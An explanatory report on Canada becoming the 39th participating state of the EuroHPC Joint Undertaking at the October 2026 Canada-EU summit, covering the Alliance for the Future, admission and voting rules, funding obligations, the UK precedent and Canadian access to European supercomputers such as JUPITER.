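# Canada's entry into the European supercomputer programme and its 2026 partnership with the EU

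## What Canada and the EU agreed in Montreal

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, hosted the 21st summit between Canada and the European Union in Montreal on 29 and 30 October 2026. António Costa, president of the European Council (where the heads of the EU's governments meet), and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), represented the EU. On the second day, the three leaders launched a partnership called the Alliance for the Future, which covers areas including trade, energy, defence and student exchanges. The same day, Canada became the 39th participating state of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers and shares them among its members.

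The leaders announced the Alliance and Canada's EuroHPC membership together. The membership is a single, narrow step that is already complete, while the Alliance is a broad political programme, much of which officials have yet to negotiate.

On the Thursday, which was mostly preparation, the leaders met business executives, as The Canadian Press reported in *Canada-European Union summit in Montreal concludes today with digital trade on agenda* (2026). Costa told the audience that a digital trade agreement was coming and would complement the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA), which Canada and the EU signed in 2016. He put trade between the two at more than €130 billion in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada's EU ties grow with digital trade accord and defence collaboration* (2026). Canada also announced that it would take a stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI company that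 is in effect acquiring its German counterpart Aleph Alpha.

Canada and the EU issued the joint statement on the Friday, along with more than twenty new measures, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI and digital innovation, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, spoke for the technology projects. Solomon described EuroHPC as "access to a compute power no one can build alone" (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026).

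### The Alliance for the Future

In the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders said the Alliance aims to create "a common prosperity and economic security space". Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026) lists its six areas: trade and regulation; digital, research and communications technologies; critical raw materials and energy; financial services; security and preparedness; and ties between people. Carney's office added that a "variable geometry" of like-minded countries would take part. This is EU jargon for different groups of countries joining different projects, so some areas of the Alliance may eventually have more than two parties.

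The joint statement is a political declaration that contains few obligations. The leaders aim to align their strategies and bring their standards closer. They will also develop a framework for cooperation on democratic resilience and strengthen consultation on foreign policy. On computing, they promise joint work on digital infrastructure, from "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure" to data, models and software. They also set out a principle of reciprocity for the industrial sectors in which both sides have agreed to deepen cooperation. Binding commitments are in separate instruments, such as the digital trade agreement or Canada's membership of EuroHPC, each with its own timetable.

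Carney wants to reduce Canada's reliance on the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, has put tariffs on Canadian goods. Reuters' *Canada, EU officials Drop 'Associate Member' From Joint Summit Declaration* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, while the EU accounts for about 9% of Canada's total trade. The first figure covers only exports and the second all trade, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. Julian Karaguesian, a former adviser at Canada's finance ministry, told Reuters that the summit was "a bit of a show" and that Canada's effort to get closer to the EU was very ill-defined. This criticism seems fair of the Alliance as a whole, but it applies much less to EuroHPC membership, because Canada joined an existing organisation with machines that are already running.

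### What EuroHPC is

A supercomputer consists of many processors, often thousands, connected by a fast network so that they can work on one calculation at the same time. Scientists use supercomputers to forecast weather or model materials, and developers use them to train AI models. The fastest run at around one exaflop, or a billion billion (10 to the power of 18) arithmetic operations per second. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 billion years to do what an exaflop machine does in one second.

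Exaflops measure how fast a machine runs, not how much of it a research team will get. In AI work, that share is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip on which developers train most AI models. A team that runs 1,000 of these chips for a full day uses 24,000 GPU-hours.

Most European countries would struggle to buy a supercomputer of this size alone, and EuroHPC exists to spread the cost. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) describes the body as a funding agency under EU law that pools European and national money to buy supercomputing infrastructure and invest in research on the technology, software and skills. The EU's share comes largely from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for much of the hardware and skills work, and Horizon Europe, the EU's research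 funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Participating states also contribute. In December 2024, for instance, seven Member States and the EU pledged a total of €1.5 billion to buy new supercomputers and expand existing ones, as Osman and Hemmadi reported in *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies* (2025).

When Canada joined, the network had 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", by McLauchlan's count. Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of particles or circuits and are still largely experimental. An AI factory is a EuroHPC centre that combines an AI-capable supercomputer with support for the companies and researchers who use it. The categories overlap, so adding the three numbers would count some machines twice. The number of machines is also a poor measure of computing power, since one very large system can outperform a dozen small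 ones. In Montreal, both governments put forward JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that is among the most powerful in the world.

According to EuroHPC JU, membership will allow Canadians to use its supercomputing, AI and quantum resources, and Canadian scientists to work with European colleagues on its research projects. EuroHPC JU also ties Canada's entry to the EU's goal of "strategic autonomy" in computing, meaning the ability to manage without unreliable suppliers. It is a little odd for a country across the Atlantic to join an organisation with that purpose, but both sides evidently think that autonomy from the United States and China is easier to achieve together.

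Several of the terms are easy to confuse. A Member State is a country that belongs to the EU. A participating state is a country that belongs to EuroHPC, which includes non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom. An associated country is a non-EU country with an agreement to take part in an EU funding programme, and Canada has been one for Horizon Europe since 2024. All three terms are distinct from "associate member" of the EU, which Carney hopes Canada will become.

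### From the 1996 science agreement to membership

Canada joined EuroHPC through research policy, after a long period of slow progress. In 1996 Canada and the EU signed an Agreement for Scientific and Technological Cooperation, a general framework for their researchers to work together. Canada did not enter an EU research programme as an associated country until nearly three decades later.

In that step, in 2024, Canada associated itself with only Pillar II of Horizon Europe, which funds joint projects on shared problems such as health, climate and energy, and on industrial technology. The European Research Council's grants to individual scientists belong to a different pillar. In a joint statement that the Prime Minister of Canada published at the time, the two sides listed fields of interest, including oceans, raw materials, AI, cybersecurity and digital infrastructure. They did not list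 supercomputers, though digital infrastructure is a related field.

Carney, Costa and von der Leyen met in Brussels on 23 June 2025 and adopted the New EU-Canada Strategic Partnership of the Future, the direct forerunner of the Montreal Alliance. In the summit text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, they said they intended to cooperate on AI factories and "to link our high-performance computing infrastructure". The annex set out a more modest aim, to expand cooperation on access to such infrastructure "through Horizon Europe". The passages on computing did not mention a Canadian seat in EuroHPC.

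Canada and the EU set up a Digital Partnership in 2023 to cooperate on subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and online platforms. Solomon and Virkkunen chaired the first meeting of its steering council in Montreal on 8 December 2025. By that month, Canada's possible membership in EuroHPC was public. Virkkunen told The Logic, a Canadian business newsroom, that the EU would like Canada to be EuroHPC's first offshore member. The Logic presented her remark in the context of Washington's push for technological dominance. Virkkunen did not want the EU to depend on any one country for AI and quantum technology, and conceded that it could not be competitive alone.

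Solomon and Virkkunen also signed two memoranda that day, one on AI and one on digital credentials, the electronic proofs of identity and qualification that people can present online. The AI memorandum is sometimes taken for the origin of the computing deal, and its contents do not bear that out. As the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it, the two sides agreed to do four things:

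- cooperate more on fundamental research;
- carry forward a roadmap of the G7 group of large economies for the adoption of AI;
- share more information on standards, regulation and the development of talent;
- encourage the use of AI in strategic sectors of the economy.

That account does not mention supercomputer time. The closest commitment is in the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting* (2025), in which both sides said they intended to collaborate on the "deployment, access and use" of large European and Canadian AI infrastructures. The statement does not name EuroHPC either, but it does mention other topics later included in the Montreal package, such as work on Destination Earth (the EU's digital model of the planet) and on subsea cables.

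The two sides described the meeting somewhat differently. *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates it to 7 December and refers to memoranda of "cooperation" where Canada uses "understanding". It also credits the meeting with concrete deliverables on AI factories and supercomputers. The last claim is generous, since the participants had only a statement of intent on supercomputers. Canada did not become a participating state until 30 October 2026, a little under eleven months later.

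### What is done, what is concluded and what is open

The outcomes of the summit had reached very different stages, and the word "announced" hides the difference.

Canada officially joined EuroHPC on 30 October 2026, as EuroHPC JU states, and the Prime Minister of Canada also says that the country "has joined". Membership allows Canadian researchers and businesses to apply for computing time, but did not itself give any to Canadian laboratories.

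The digital trade agreement is at an earlier stage. Carney's office wrote that Canada and the EU had "concluded" it, and Xinhua reported that negotiations had concluded. Gillies (2026) was the most exact, writing in the Associated Press report *Prime Minister Carney expects to conclude talks in June* that the two sides had concluded *substantive* negotiations. This normally means that the negotiators have settled the content. Lawyers still have to check the text, translators have to put it into the EU's languages, and both sides have to sign it and complete their own approval procedures. Until then, the agreement changes nothing for companies that sell online across the Atlantic.

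The word "concluded" does not establish when the digital agreement will take effect, and CETA is a discouraging precedent. Nine years after CETA was signed, the Government of Canada's *Joint declaration following the fourth Canada-European Union Joint Ministerial Committee Meeting* (2025) still referred to its "provisional application". Most of CETA works in practice, but its ratification is incomplete. The comparison may be too harsh, since CETA needs the approval of every Member State's national institutions and a narrower digital agreement may not.

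Two other texts were at a similar stage in October. Canada and the EU had finished negotiating a competition agreement, which is meant to let their authorities act together against companies that break the rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Canada and the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had finished negotiating an agreement to encourage European investment in Canadian critical minerals. Canada and the EU had thus met two goals from the Brussels list of June 2025, which were to complete negotiations on the competition agreement and to launch work on the digital trade agreement.

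Canada still has to negotiate its place in the next Horizon programme, because its 2024 association covers only the present one, which runs to 2027. In June 2025 the leaders spoke of "exploring" Canadian participation in the successor. In Montreal, sixteen months later, they went further and said they would launch negotiations for Canada to join it, but the talks had not yet begun. A larger Canadian role in Erasmus+, the EU's student and skills exchange programme, and a link between the two sides' instant payment systems are also still to be negotiated. A working group will explore whether to open the banking and insurance markets further.

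### The "associate member" idea

Canada's possible associate membership of the EU drew the most attention at the summit and is also the least settled part of it. Von der Leyen suggested the idea some six weeks before Montreal, at about the same time as Carney addressed the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 17 September (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney delivers an address to the European Parliament*, 2026). The EU has never had an associate member, and its law does not define one.

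Diplomats told Reuters that a group of countries led by Germany argued that they could not agree to associate membership because the concept had no legal status and no worked-out content. An earlier draft of the summit declaration had called Canada an associate member at least twice and acknowledged that defining the term would take another year. The final text dropped the term, and the leaders instead agreed to define, by their 2027 summit, an "ever-closer association" that stops short of full membership.

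Carney kept using the term regardless. Two days before the summit opened, on 27 October, he told reporters that names did not matter and that formal negotiations would take another year. Smith (2026) reported the next day, in *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces*, that work on the definition was a lower priority than more immediate goals. Yet at the close of the summit Carney spoke of Canada "becoming the European Union's first Associate Member", and his office put the phrase in bold in its news release. He also said that Canadian ministers and European commissioners would meet in March, and that he expects to conclude the talks when he attends European Council meetings in June. Euronews (2026) reported that target in *Canada aims to become EU's 'associate member' by June 2027*.

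The June date comes from Carney. The EU's leaders committed in writing to defining a relationship by the next summit, but not to a name for it. The German-led objection was to an empty label, so negotiators could in principle answer it by agreeing on what the label would mean. They would have to settle what an associate member pays, which rules it adopts and where it has a say. On 30 October, Carney said that the "substance, scale and scope" were still to be determined. Trump called the proposal "laughable" and said that the United States might stop trading with Europe "on many things" if he considered the move a hostile act. Canada was still in trade talks with Washington at the time.

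Canada did not yet have associate membership in late November 2026. The Logic reported on 23 November that Canada's Conservatives were pressing Carney to conclude an EU trade deal first. Canada's seat in EuroHPC does not depend on the outcome, because Canada took it up as a non-EU country when the status of associate member did not exist.

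## How a non-EU country joins EuroHPC, and what it pays and decides

Twelve of EuroHPC's 39 participating states are outside the EU: Albania, Canada, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. EuroHPC operates under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which ministers from the EU's member states adopted in 2021. The regulation names six of the twelve as members, four of them on condition that they were associated with an EU programme that funds EuroHPC. The other six, including Canada, joined later by application.

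### Admission

Article 3 of EuroHPC's Statutes, which are annexed to the regulation, sets out the procedure. A non-EU country must first be associated with either Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. Canada has met this condition since 2024 through Horizon Europe. Its association covers only one part of that programme, but Article 3 does not distinguish between full and partial association.

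The candidate's government then applies to the Governing Board, on which the Commission and each participating state have one representative. The government must accept the Statutes and EuroHPC's other rules in writing, give its reasons for wanting to join, and explain how its national strategy fits EuroHPC's objectives. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the 2021 law in January, changing the required strategy from a supercomputing strategy to a "supercomputing or quantum technology strategy", so a country can now apply on the basis of its quantum work alone. Canada, which also plans a large supercomputer of its own, could have applied on either basis.

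The Board assesses how relevant the candidate is to EuroHPC's mission and what it would add, and may ask for clarification before deciding. A country that meets every formal condition still has no right to a seat, and the Board has no deadline for its decision. Article 3 also makes contributing to EuroHPC's funding a condition of membership.

Board members have to seek consensus on an application. If they do not reach it, admission needs the votes of the Commission and at least half of the participating states, which in Canada's case meant 19 of the 38 existing members. The procedure does not require the EU to amend the regulation or national parliaments to ratify anything. This helps explain how Canada could join while most of the Alliance for the Future was still under negotiation.

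EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists no Board decision with Canada in its title among those published between late July and late November 2026. The numbering has gaps (numbers 55 and 57 are missing, for example), so the Board may have approved Canada's entry in a decision that EuroHPC has not posted. Canada has clearly joined, since EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists Nipun Vats as the country's member and Sheila Kennedy as the substitute.

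According to EuroHPC JU's *News*, Albania became the 36th participating state on the day of the Board's 49th meeting in Luxembourg. Western Balkans Info Hub's *Albania Joins the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* dates that meeting to June 2025. Canada instead became a member at a summit in Montreal. Presumably the Board had already agreed and the leaders chose the occasion.

Canada could probably have attended Board meetings before it joined. A country whose researchers are eligible for EuroHPC projects under Horizon Europe may send an observer, who receives the papers and can normally speak but has no vote. As a member, Canada has a vote, but its weight varies greatly with the subject.

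### Votes on the Governing Board

The Commission casts 50% of the votes on behalf of the EU and cannot split them. No decision can pass without these votes. The participating states hold the other 50%, which they divide differently depending on the subject. The table assumes 39 participating states, of which 27 are Member States.

| Subject of the vote | Who holds the states' 50% | Support needed besides the EU's votes | Canada's share of all votes |
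|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, administrative budget, executive director, conditions of access to machines | All states equally | 20 of 39 states | About 1.3% |
| Plans to buy machines, choice of hosting entities | Member States only | 15 of 27 Member States, with 65% of their population | None |
| Tenders for a particular machine, and its later transfer to the host | The states that paid for it, in proportion | States that made at least half of the states' contribution | None, unless Canada helps to pay |
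| Research, skills, networks, international cooperation | All states equally, then Member States only | 22 of 39 states, then 15 of 27 with 65% of the population | About 1.3% in the first round, none in the second |

Canada's 1.3% of the vote on general matters is 50% divided by 39. The threshold counts absent members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. General matters include the fees for commercial use and the conditions of access to the Union's share, which is the part of each machine's computing time that EuroHPC itself allocates. Canada therefore has the same vote as Germany or France on the rules by which Canadian researchers get European computing time.

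A non-EU country has no vote on which machines EuroHPC plans to buy or which computing centres (the hosting entities) will run them. For those decisions, the Council of the European Union reserved the states' half of the votes for EU Member States.

Participating states can form a consortium to pay for a machine jointly, and an existing consortium can invite others if the Commission agrees. When the Board makes decisions about that machine, the states share half of the votes in proportion to their contributions. If Canada joined a consortium and made a tenth of the states' contribution, it would hold 5% of the total votes when the Board approved a supplier. Canada would also receive some of the consortium's computing time, in a proportion that the members agree among themselves. The machine would still have to be located in a Member State.

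Decisions on research take two rounds of voting. All 39 states vote in the first, where the Commission needs the support of 22. Blocking a proposal therefore takes 18 states, and the twelve non-EU members would need six Member States to join them. Only the Member States vote in the second round, so Canada can help block a research programme in the first round but cannot help pass it in the final vote.

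The regulation's preamble suggests a slightly narrower right, under which non-EU members should vote on activities funded by the programmes with which they are associated. Canada's vote on EuroHPC's research is secure because Horizon Europe funds it. Its vote on skills is less certain because the Digital Europe Programme funds most of that work, although the voting article itself does not contain this limit.

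The Council of the European Union's January 2026 amendment kept these voting shares and added rules for AI gigafactories. These are planned European facilities for building and running very large AI models. They would be much larger than today's AI factories, and private partners would pay for most of them. Only the Commission and Member States vote on which gigafactories to support. The states that helped pay for a particular gigafactory vote on matters concerning the public body that oversees it, in proportion to their contributions.

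Canada's influence may exceed its 1.3% vote, because the Board must seek consensus before voting and a persistent member can win concessions at that stage. But Canada can only try to persuade other members on EuroHPC's most expensive decisions.

### What membership costs

EuroHPC has no fixed membership fee. The EU pays its administrative costs, up to €92 million. The participating states must together contribute at least as much as the EU does in total. They arrange among themselves how to reach that sum, and each government sets its own amount.

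The ministers raised the EU's maximum contribution in January 2026, by about a third.

| Source of the EU's contribution | 2021 regulation | January 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | €900 million | €1,660 million |
| Digital Europe Programme | €1,981 million | €2,142 million |
| Connecting Europe Facility (cross-border networks) | €200 million | €320 million |
| Total | €3,081 million | €4,122 million |

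Nearly three-quarters of the increase is in Horizon Europe, the programme Canada is associated with. This is good for Canadian researchers, but perhaps less so than it looks, because in the same amendment the Council of the European Union deleted a clause that had reserved EuroHPC's Horizon money for research and innovation projects. EuroHPC may therefore be able to spend some of the extra €760 million on other things.

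A Member State can contribute by paying for a machine that it hosts. Canada cannot host one, so it has two main options. It can join a consortium and help pay for a machine elsewhere, or it can match the grants that EuroHPC makes to Canadian participants in research projects. Matching grants is the more natural choice for a new member without a share in any machine.

Each year, before the Board adopts the next work programme, which sets out the planned calls and their budgets, each participating state must give EuroHPC an indicative figure for its research contribution. The state must also sign an administrative agreement on how it will pay participants from its own country and report on the payments. If the state lets EuroHPC pay out the national money, a participant signs one grant agreement; otherwise, the participant deals with two funders.

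The Board is supposed to adopt the 2027 programme by the end of December 2026, so Canada had only two months after joining to give its first funding figure. The deadline may be less strict in practice, since EuroHPC JU had published nine amendments to the 2026 programme by mid-November.

There is no known published figure for how much Canada has committed. The cost will depend partly on how much Canadian participants win in grants that Canada must match. Canada would owe no matching funds if they won no such grants, and at least €5 million a year if they won €5 million a year. Canada also pays into Horizon Europe as an associated country, so a small part of the EU's money for EuroHPC may come from Canadian taxpayers.

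A member that does not pay what it promised receives a written warning and a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the Board decides whether to expel it or take some other measure. The member cannot vote until it has paid, and the other members do not have to cover the shortfall.

### A Canadian partner in a research project

Canadian organisations can receive EuroHPC grants only for projects funded by a programme Canada is associated with, which for now means Horizon Europe. These grants pay for research, for example on processors or scientific software, and are separate from computing time.

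Consider a Canadian university that joins a European consortium to develop software for large supercomputers. Its own part of the work has eligible costs of €1 million. Suppose that EuroHPC reimburses half of such costs. (The numbers are invented, because the Board sets the rates for each call and can set different ones for smaller companies.)

The consortium submits one proposal to EuroHPC, whose evaluators rank it against the others. Canada cannot substitute its own ranking for theirs. If the Board selects the project, EuroHPC pays the university €500,000 and Canada pays at least the same amount. Together, these payments cover the university's full cost. Canada pays nothing towards the German or Spanish partners, whose own governments match their grants.

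Canada may refuse, on grounds of national strategic priorities, to fund a Canadian applicant even when EuroHPC's evaluators have ranked the project highly. This veto covers only Canada's own money, so Canada cannot use it to stop the project or withhold EuroHPC's part of the grant. The university would have to find the missing €500,000 or leave the consortium.

The table shows how the costs would fall in four cases, each with a Canadian partner whose eligible costs are €1 million.

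| Case | EuroHPC pays | Canada pays | Partner must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, EuroHPC rate of 50% | €500,000 | €500,000 | nothing |
| Company, EuroHPC rate of 35% | €350,000 | €350,000 | €300,000 |
| University, EuroHPC rate of 50%, Canada uses its veto | €500,000 | nothing | €500,000 |
| University, early-stage quantum research | €1,000,000 | nothing | nothing |

The last case follows from a rule the Council of the European Union introduced in January 2026. Each work programme must now include some quantum research for which the EU pays all the eligible costs. The rule covers work up to level 5 on the nine-point scale of technology readiness, roughly the stage at which researchers test a technology in realistic conditions. The Council set aside €160 million of Horizon Europe money for quantum research and innovation. These projects would be the cheapest way for Canada to take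 part, if the calls are open to it. They may not be, because the Council also told EuroHPC's new quantum advisers to consider "dual-use risks" (possible military uses of civilian technology).

### The United Kingdom's experience

The United Kingdom joined EuroHPC on 13 May 2024. It is the closest precedent for Canada because it is also a large, rich research country outside the EU that has its own supercomputers and qualified through Horizon Europe. According to the UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* (2024), British researchers had already secured access to future EuroHPC machines through the country's Horizon deal in November 2023. Membership mainly added the chance to compete for research grants.

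The British government valued this at more than £770 million between 2021 and 2027. That was the whole Horizon Europe part of EuroHPC's budget, for which every eligible country competes, and three of the seven years had already passed. Any similar figure for Canada is best read as the size of the fund, not the amount Canada can expect to win.

British organisations could not receive grants from the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility, because the United Kingdom did not pay into either. Those two programmes supplied about 71% of the EU's contribution under the original budget, and about 60% under the January 2026 figures. Canada is better placed than the United Kingdom was in 2024, but it faces the same exclusion from most of the EU's money unless it also associates with these programmes.

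Although the United Kingdom took part in Horizon Europe, a limited number of EuroHPC projects in 2024 were open only to Member States, and applicants had to check the conditions of each call. The United Kingdom's Horizon deal provided for a refund from the EU whenever such restrictions affected Horizon funds. Canada cannot assume that it has the same protection, because the refund comes from that deal and not from EuroHPC's rules.

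The UK joined EuroHPC before explaining how researchers would obtain the matching funds. The government promised to match EuroHPC grants case by case and said that details would follow "in due course". Canada would not be unusual if it did the same, but a Canadian team preparing a bid needs to know whether Canada will provide the national half of the funding.

The United Kingdom still had its seat on the Board in late 2026, with Emma Hindley as its member and a separate substitute for quantum matters. This is evidence that the arrangement has lasted, but not that it has benefited the UK. A better test of the benefit would be how much grant money British teams have won since May 2024 and how many calls they could not enter.

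### Security limits, withdrawal and expiry

When EuroHPC buys a machine, the Board may restrict which suppliers can bid, either for security reasons or to protect the EU's strategic autonomy. A Canadian maker of quantum computers could therefore lose a contract for reasons unrelated to price or quality, even if Canada is a participating state in good standing. In January 2026, the ministers strengthened this side of EuroHPC's mission by adding that its work should rest "as far as possible on a European supply chain".

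EuroHPC membership improves the position of Canadian firms that want to invest in an AI gigafactory, because the call for bids must admit companies from participating states. Companies from countries outside EuroHPC face restrictions or exclusion where the EU sees a risk to its interests or security. The company that leads a bidding consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by owners there, so a Canadian firm could be a partner in a gigafactory but could not lead the consortium.

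Canada can leave EuroHPC by notifying the executive director. The withdrawal would take effect and become irrevocable six months later. Canada would still have to meet obligations that EuroHPC had approved or incurred before the notice, such as Canada's half of any approved grants. The Board can also expel a country that fails to meet its obligations, by the same kind of vote it uses to admit one.

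The deadline for new calls and tenders is a more immediate problem. Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC must launch its calls for research proposals and its tenders by 31 December 2027, though it may launch some up to a year later in justified cases, such as when money remains from the current EU budget. Canada joined fourteen months before the ordinary deadline. Because a consortium needs time to form and write a proposal, Canadian teams may have only one full annual round of research calls under the present rules.

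Horizon Europe ends at the same time, and so does Canada's association with it. Member States' ministers discussed the successor programme for 2028 to 2034 on 9 December 2025, according to *Outcomes of the EU Competitiveness Council in December*, a report from CZELO, the Czech research liaison office in Brussels. Canada still has to negotiate its place in that programme.

It is unclear whether Canada would keep its seat if those talks fail or run late. A country must be associated with an EU programme when it applies to join EuroHPC. The Council of the European Union explicitly made association a condition of membership for Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Türkiye, but Article 3 has no equivalent sentence about later entrants that lose their association. Canada might therefore keep its seat in 2028, but without association its researchers would have no claim to grants from the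 new programme, which would make the seat much less valuable.

EuroHPC exists only until 31 December 2033. The ministers allowed the extra years so that it could finish its last research projects and its work on the machines. They could extend its term or give it a new budget by amending the regulation again, as they did in January 2026. If they do not, EuroHPC will sell or scrap its machines, or transfer them to the centres or private partners that run them. It will divide any surplus among its members in proportion to what each has paid in.

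## Which European machines Canadians may use

A Canadian researcher's right to use a EuroHPC supercomputer depends mainly on when EuroHPC bought it. For machines bought after 2020, users qualify if their country is associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, and Canada has met this condition since 2024. For older machines, the country must have been associated with Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ran until 2020, and Canada was not.

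Canadians could apparently have applied to use JUPITER, the machine both governments put forward in Montreal, even before Canada joined EuroHPC. Membership probably made more difference to their access to older machines, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

### The 2020 dividing line

The Council of the European Union put the test in Article 16 of the 2021 regulation:

- Paragraph 3 covers machines that EuroHPC acquired under its original regulation of 2018. Users in Member States and in countries associated with Horizon 2020 have access.
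- Paragraph 4 covers machines that EuroHPC acquired after 2020. Users in Member States and in countries associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme have access.
- Paragraph 5 lets the Governing Board admit users from any other country "in duly justified cases", taking the EU's interests into account.

Ministers amended the regulation in 2024 and again in January 2026 but did not change these three paragraphs, none of which mentions participating states. On the text alone, users could therefore have a right to use a machine even if their country is not a member of EuroHPC, and users from a member country could lack that right.

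Paragraph 4 does not distinguish between full and partial association, so Canada's association with one part of Horizon Europe appears to be enough. The test covers users "residing, established or located" in an eligible country, so a German researcher at the University of Toronto would apply as a user in Canada, and a Canadian at a Swiss university would qualify through Switzerland. Article 16 has no condition on who owns a company, so the Toronto subsidiary of an American firm would pass this test, though it might fail a condition in a particular call.

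### The machines

EuroHPC had eleven supercomputers in operation in late 2026. McLauchlan's figure of 14 seems to include three that were not yet running: Alice Recoque in France, CASPIr in Ireland and Levente in Hungary. Slides by Ducznal list the last two as "in preparation". Canadians should qualify to use all three under paragraph 4.

The table's speeds come from EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026), and its November 2026 world rankings come from EuroHPC JU's list of machines. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

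| Machine | Petaflops (world rank) | Graphics chips | Bought | Open to Canadians before 30 October 2026? | Open now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 1,000 (5th) | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | After 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| LUMI, Finland | 380 (11th) | 11,912 AMD MI250X | Under 2018 rules | No | Probably |
| Leonardo, Italy | 241 (13th) | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | Under 2018 rules | No | Probably |
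| MareNostrum 5, Spain | 175 (18th) | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Daedalus, Greece | 86 (34th) | Nvidia GH200 | After 2020 | Yes, once in service | Yes |
| Arrhenius, Sweden | 67 (45th) | 1,528 Nvidia GH200 | After 2020 | Yes, once in service | Yes |
| MeluXina (Luxembourg), Karolina (Czechia), Discoverer (Bulgaria), Deucalion (Portugal), Vega (Slovenia) | Much slower (190th to 389th) | Small numbers of Nvidia chips | Probably under 2018 rules | Probably not | Probably |
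| Alice Recoque, France | 1,000 expected | AMD MI430X | After 2020 | Not yet running | Yes, once in service |

EuroHPC's list gives no purchase dates, so the fourth column is partly inferred. JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius all use an Nvidia chip that did not exist in 2020. The other eight running machines are older. When the United Kingdom joined in 2024, Innovation News Network listed those eight as open to British researchers and reported that the country's Horizon Europe deal covered "future" machines. This suggests the eight came under the older rule.

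MareNostrum 5 is the hardest machine to classify. According to the Wikipedia article *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, it began operating in 2023, a year after LUMI and Leonardo, and its Nvidia chips came out in 2022. EuroHPC probably completed the purchase after 2020, in which case paragraph 4 would apply and Canadians could use the machine from 2024. But it belongs to the same generation as LUMI and Leonardo, and EuroHPC may well treat all three alike.

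The regulation also does not specify whether an upgrade to an old machine counts as a new acquisition. EuroHPC opened an extension to Leonardo called LISA in 2026, and Discoverer now has 32 recent Nvidia chips alongside its original processors. A Canadian team that wants to use an upgrade like these should ask whether it is eligible before writing a proposal.

The speeds in the table are a poor guide to how quickly a machine would train an AI model. They come from LINPACK, a test in which a machine solves a very large set of linear equations with high numerical precision. AI developers can mostly use less precise arithmetic, which the same chips perform much faster. Leonardo reaches 0.24 exaflops on LINPACK, but EuroHPC puts its speed on 16-bit AI calculations at up to 10 exaflops, about forty times as fast.

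### JUPITER

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, on the campus of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. JUPITER has two parts, the Booster and the Cluster. The Booster is by far the faster and contains about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each combining a conventional processor with a graphics processor. The Cluster uses Rhea1 processors from the European company SiPearl and is for general calculations that need to move a lot of data in and out of memory.

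The Booster reached exactly 1,000 petaflops on the LINPACK test, against a theoretical peak of 1,226, according to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, placed it fourth in 2025 and fifth in both 2026 lists. The Booster drew 15.8 megawatts during the test, so it performed about 63 billion operations per second per watt. In June 2026, that made it the most energy-efficient exascale machine in the world. The centre plans to use its waste heat to warm buildings on the campus.

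EuroHPC expects researchers to use JUPITER for training large language models, designing materials, and simulating the human heart and brain. They can also use it to model the global climate in fine detail or check the results of quantum computers. Much of this work could run on a smaller machine, but more slowly. JUPITER is most useful for calculations that need thousands of chips at once, because few computers give outside researchers access to that many.

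### What membership changed for users

In Montreal, EuroHPC JU and the Canadian government both said that joining the programme gave Canada access to European supercomputers. McLauchlan reported that the government mentioned applications for JUPITER.

This is hard to reconcile with the regulation in JUPITER's case, because Canada had been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024, before the machine entered service in 2025, and paragraph 4 requires nothing else of a user's country. British officials read the rule the same way under the UK's Horizon Europe deal.

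EuroHPC's guidance to applicants is inconsistent. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, an older page, repeats the regulation's test of association, but its question-and-answer section states that "organisations from participating states are eligible" and links to the list of members. A Canadian who read only that answer before October 2026 would reasonably have concluded that applying was pointless. The regulation has legal force and a web page does not, so Canadians were very probably entitled to apply for JUPITER all along. It is less certain whether EuroHPC would have accepted them in practice, though a successful application from a Canadian team before October 2026 would show that it did.

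In its answers on AI factories, EuroHPC JU says the older machines are open to applicants from Member States, participating states and countries associated with Horizon 2020. It describes these machines as acquired "before 2020", which presumably means those it bought under the 2018 regulation. It also adds participating states, which are not mentioned in paragraph 3. If EuroHPC JU applies this guidance, Canadians gained access to LUMI, Leonardo and several smaller machines on 30 October 2026.

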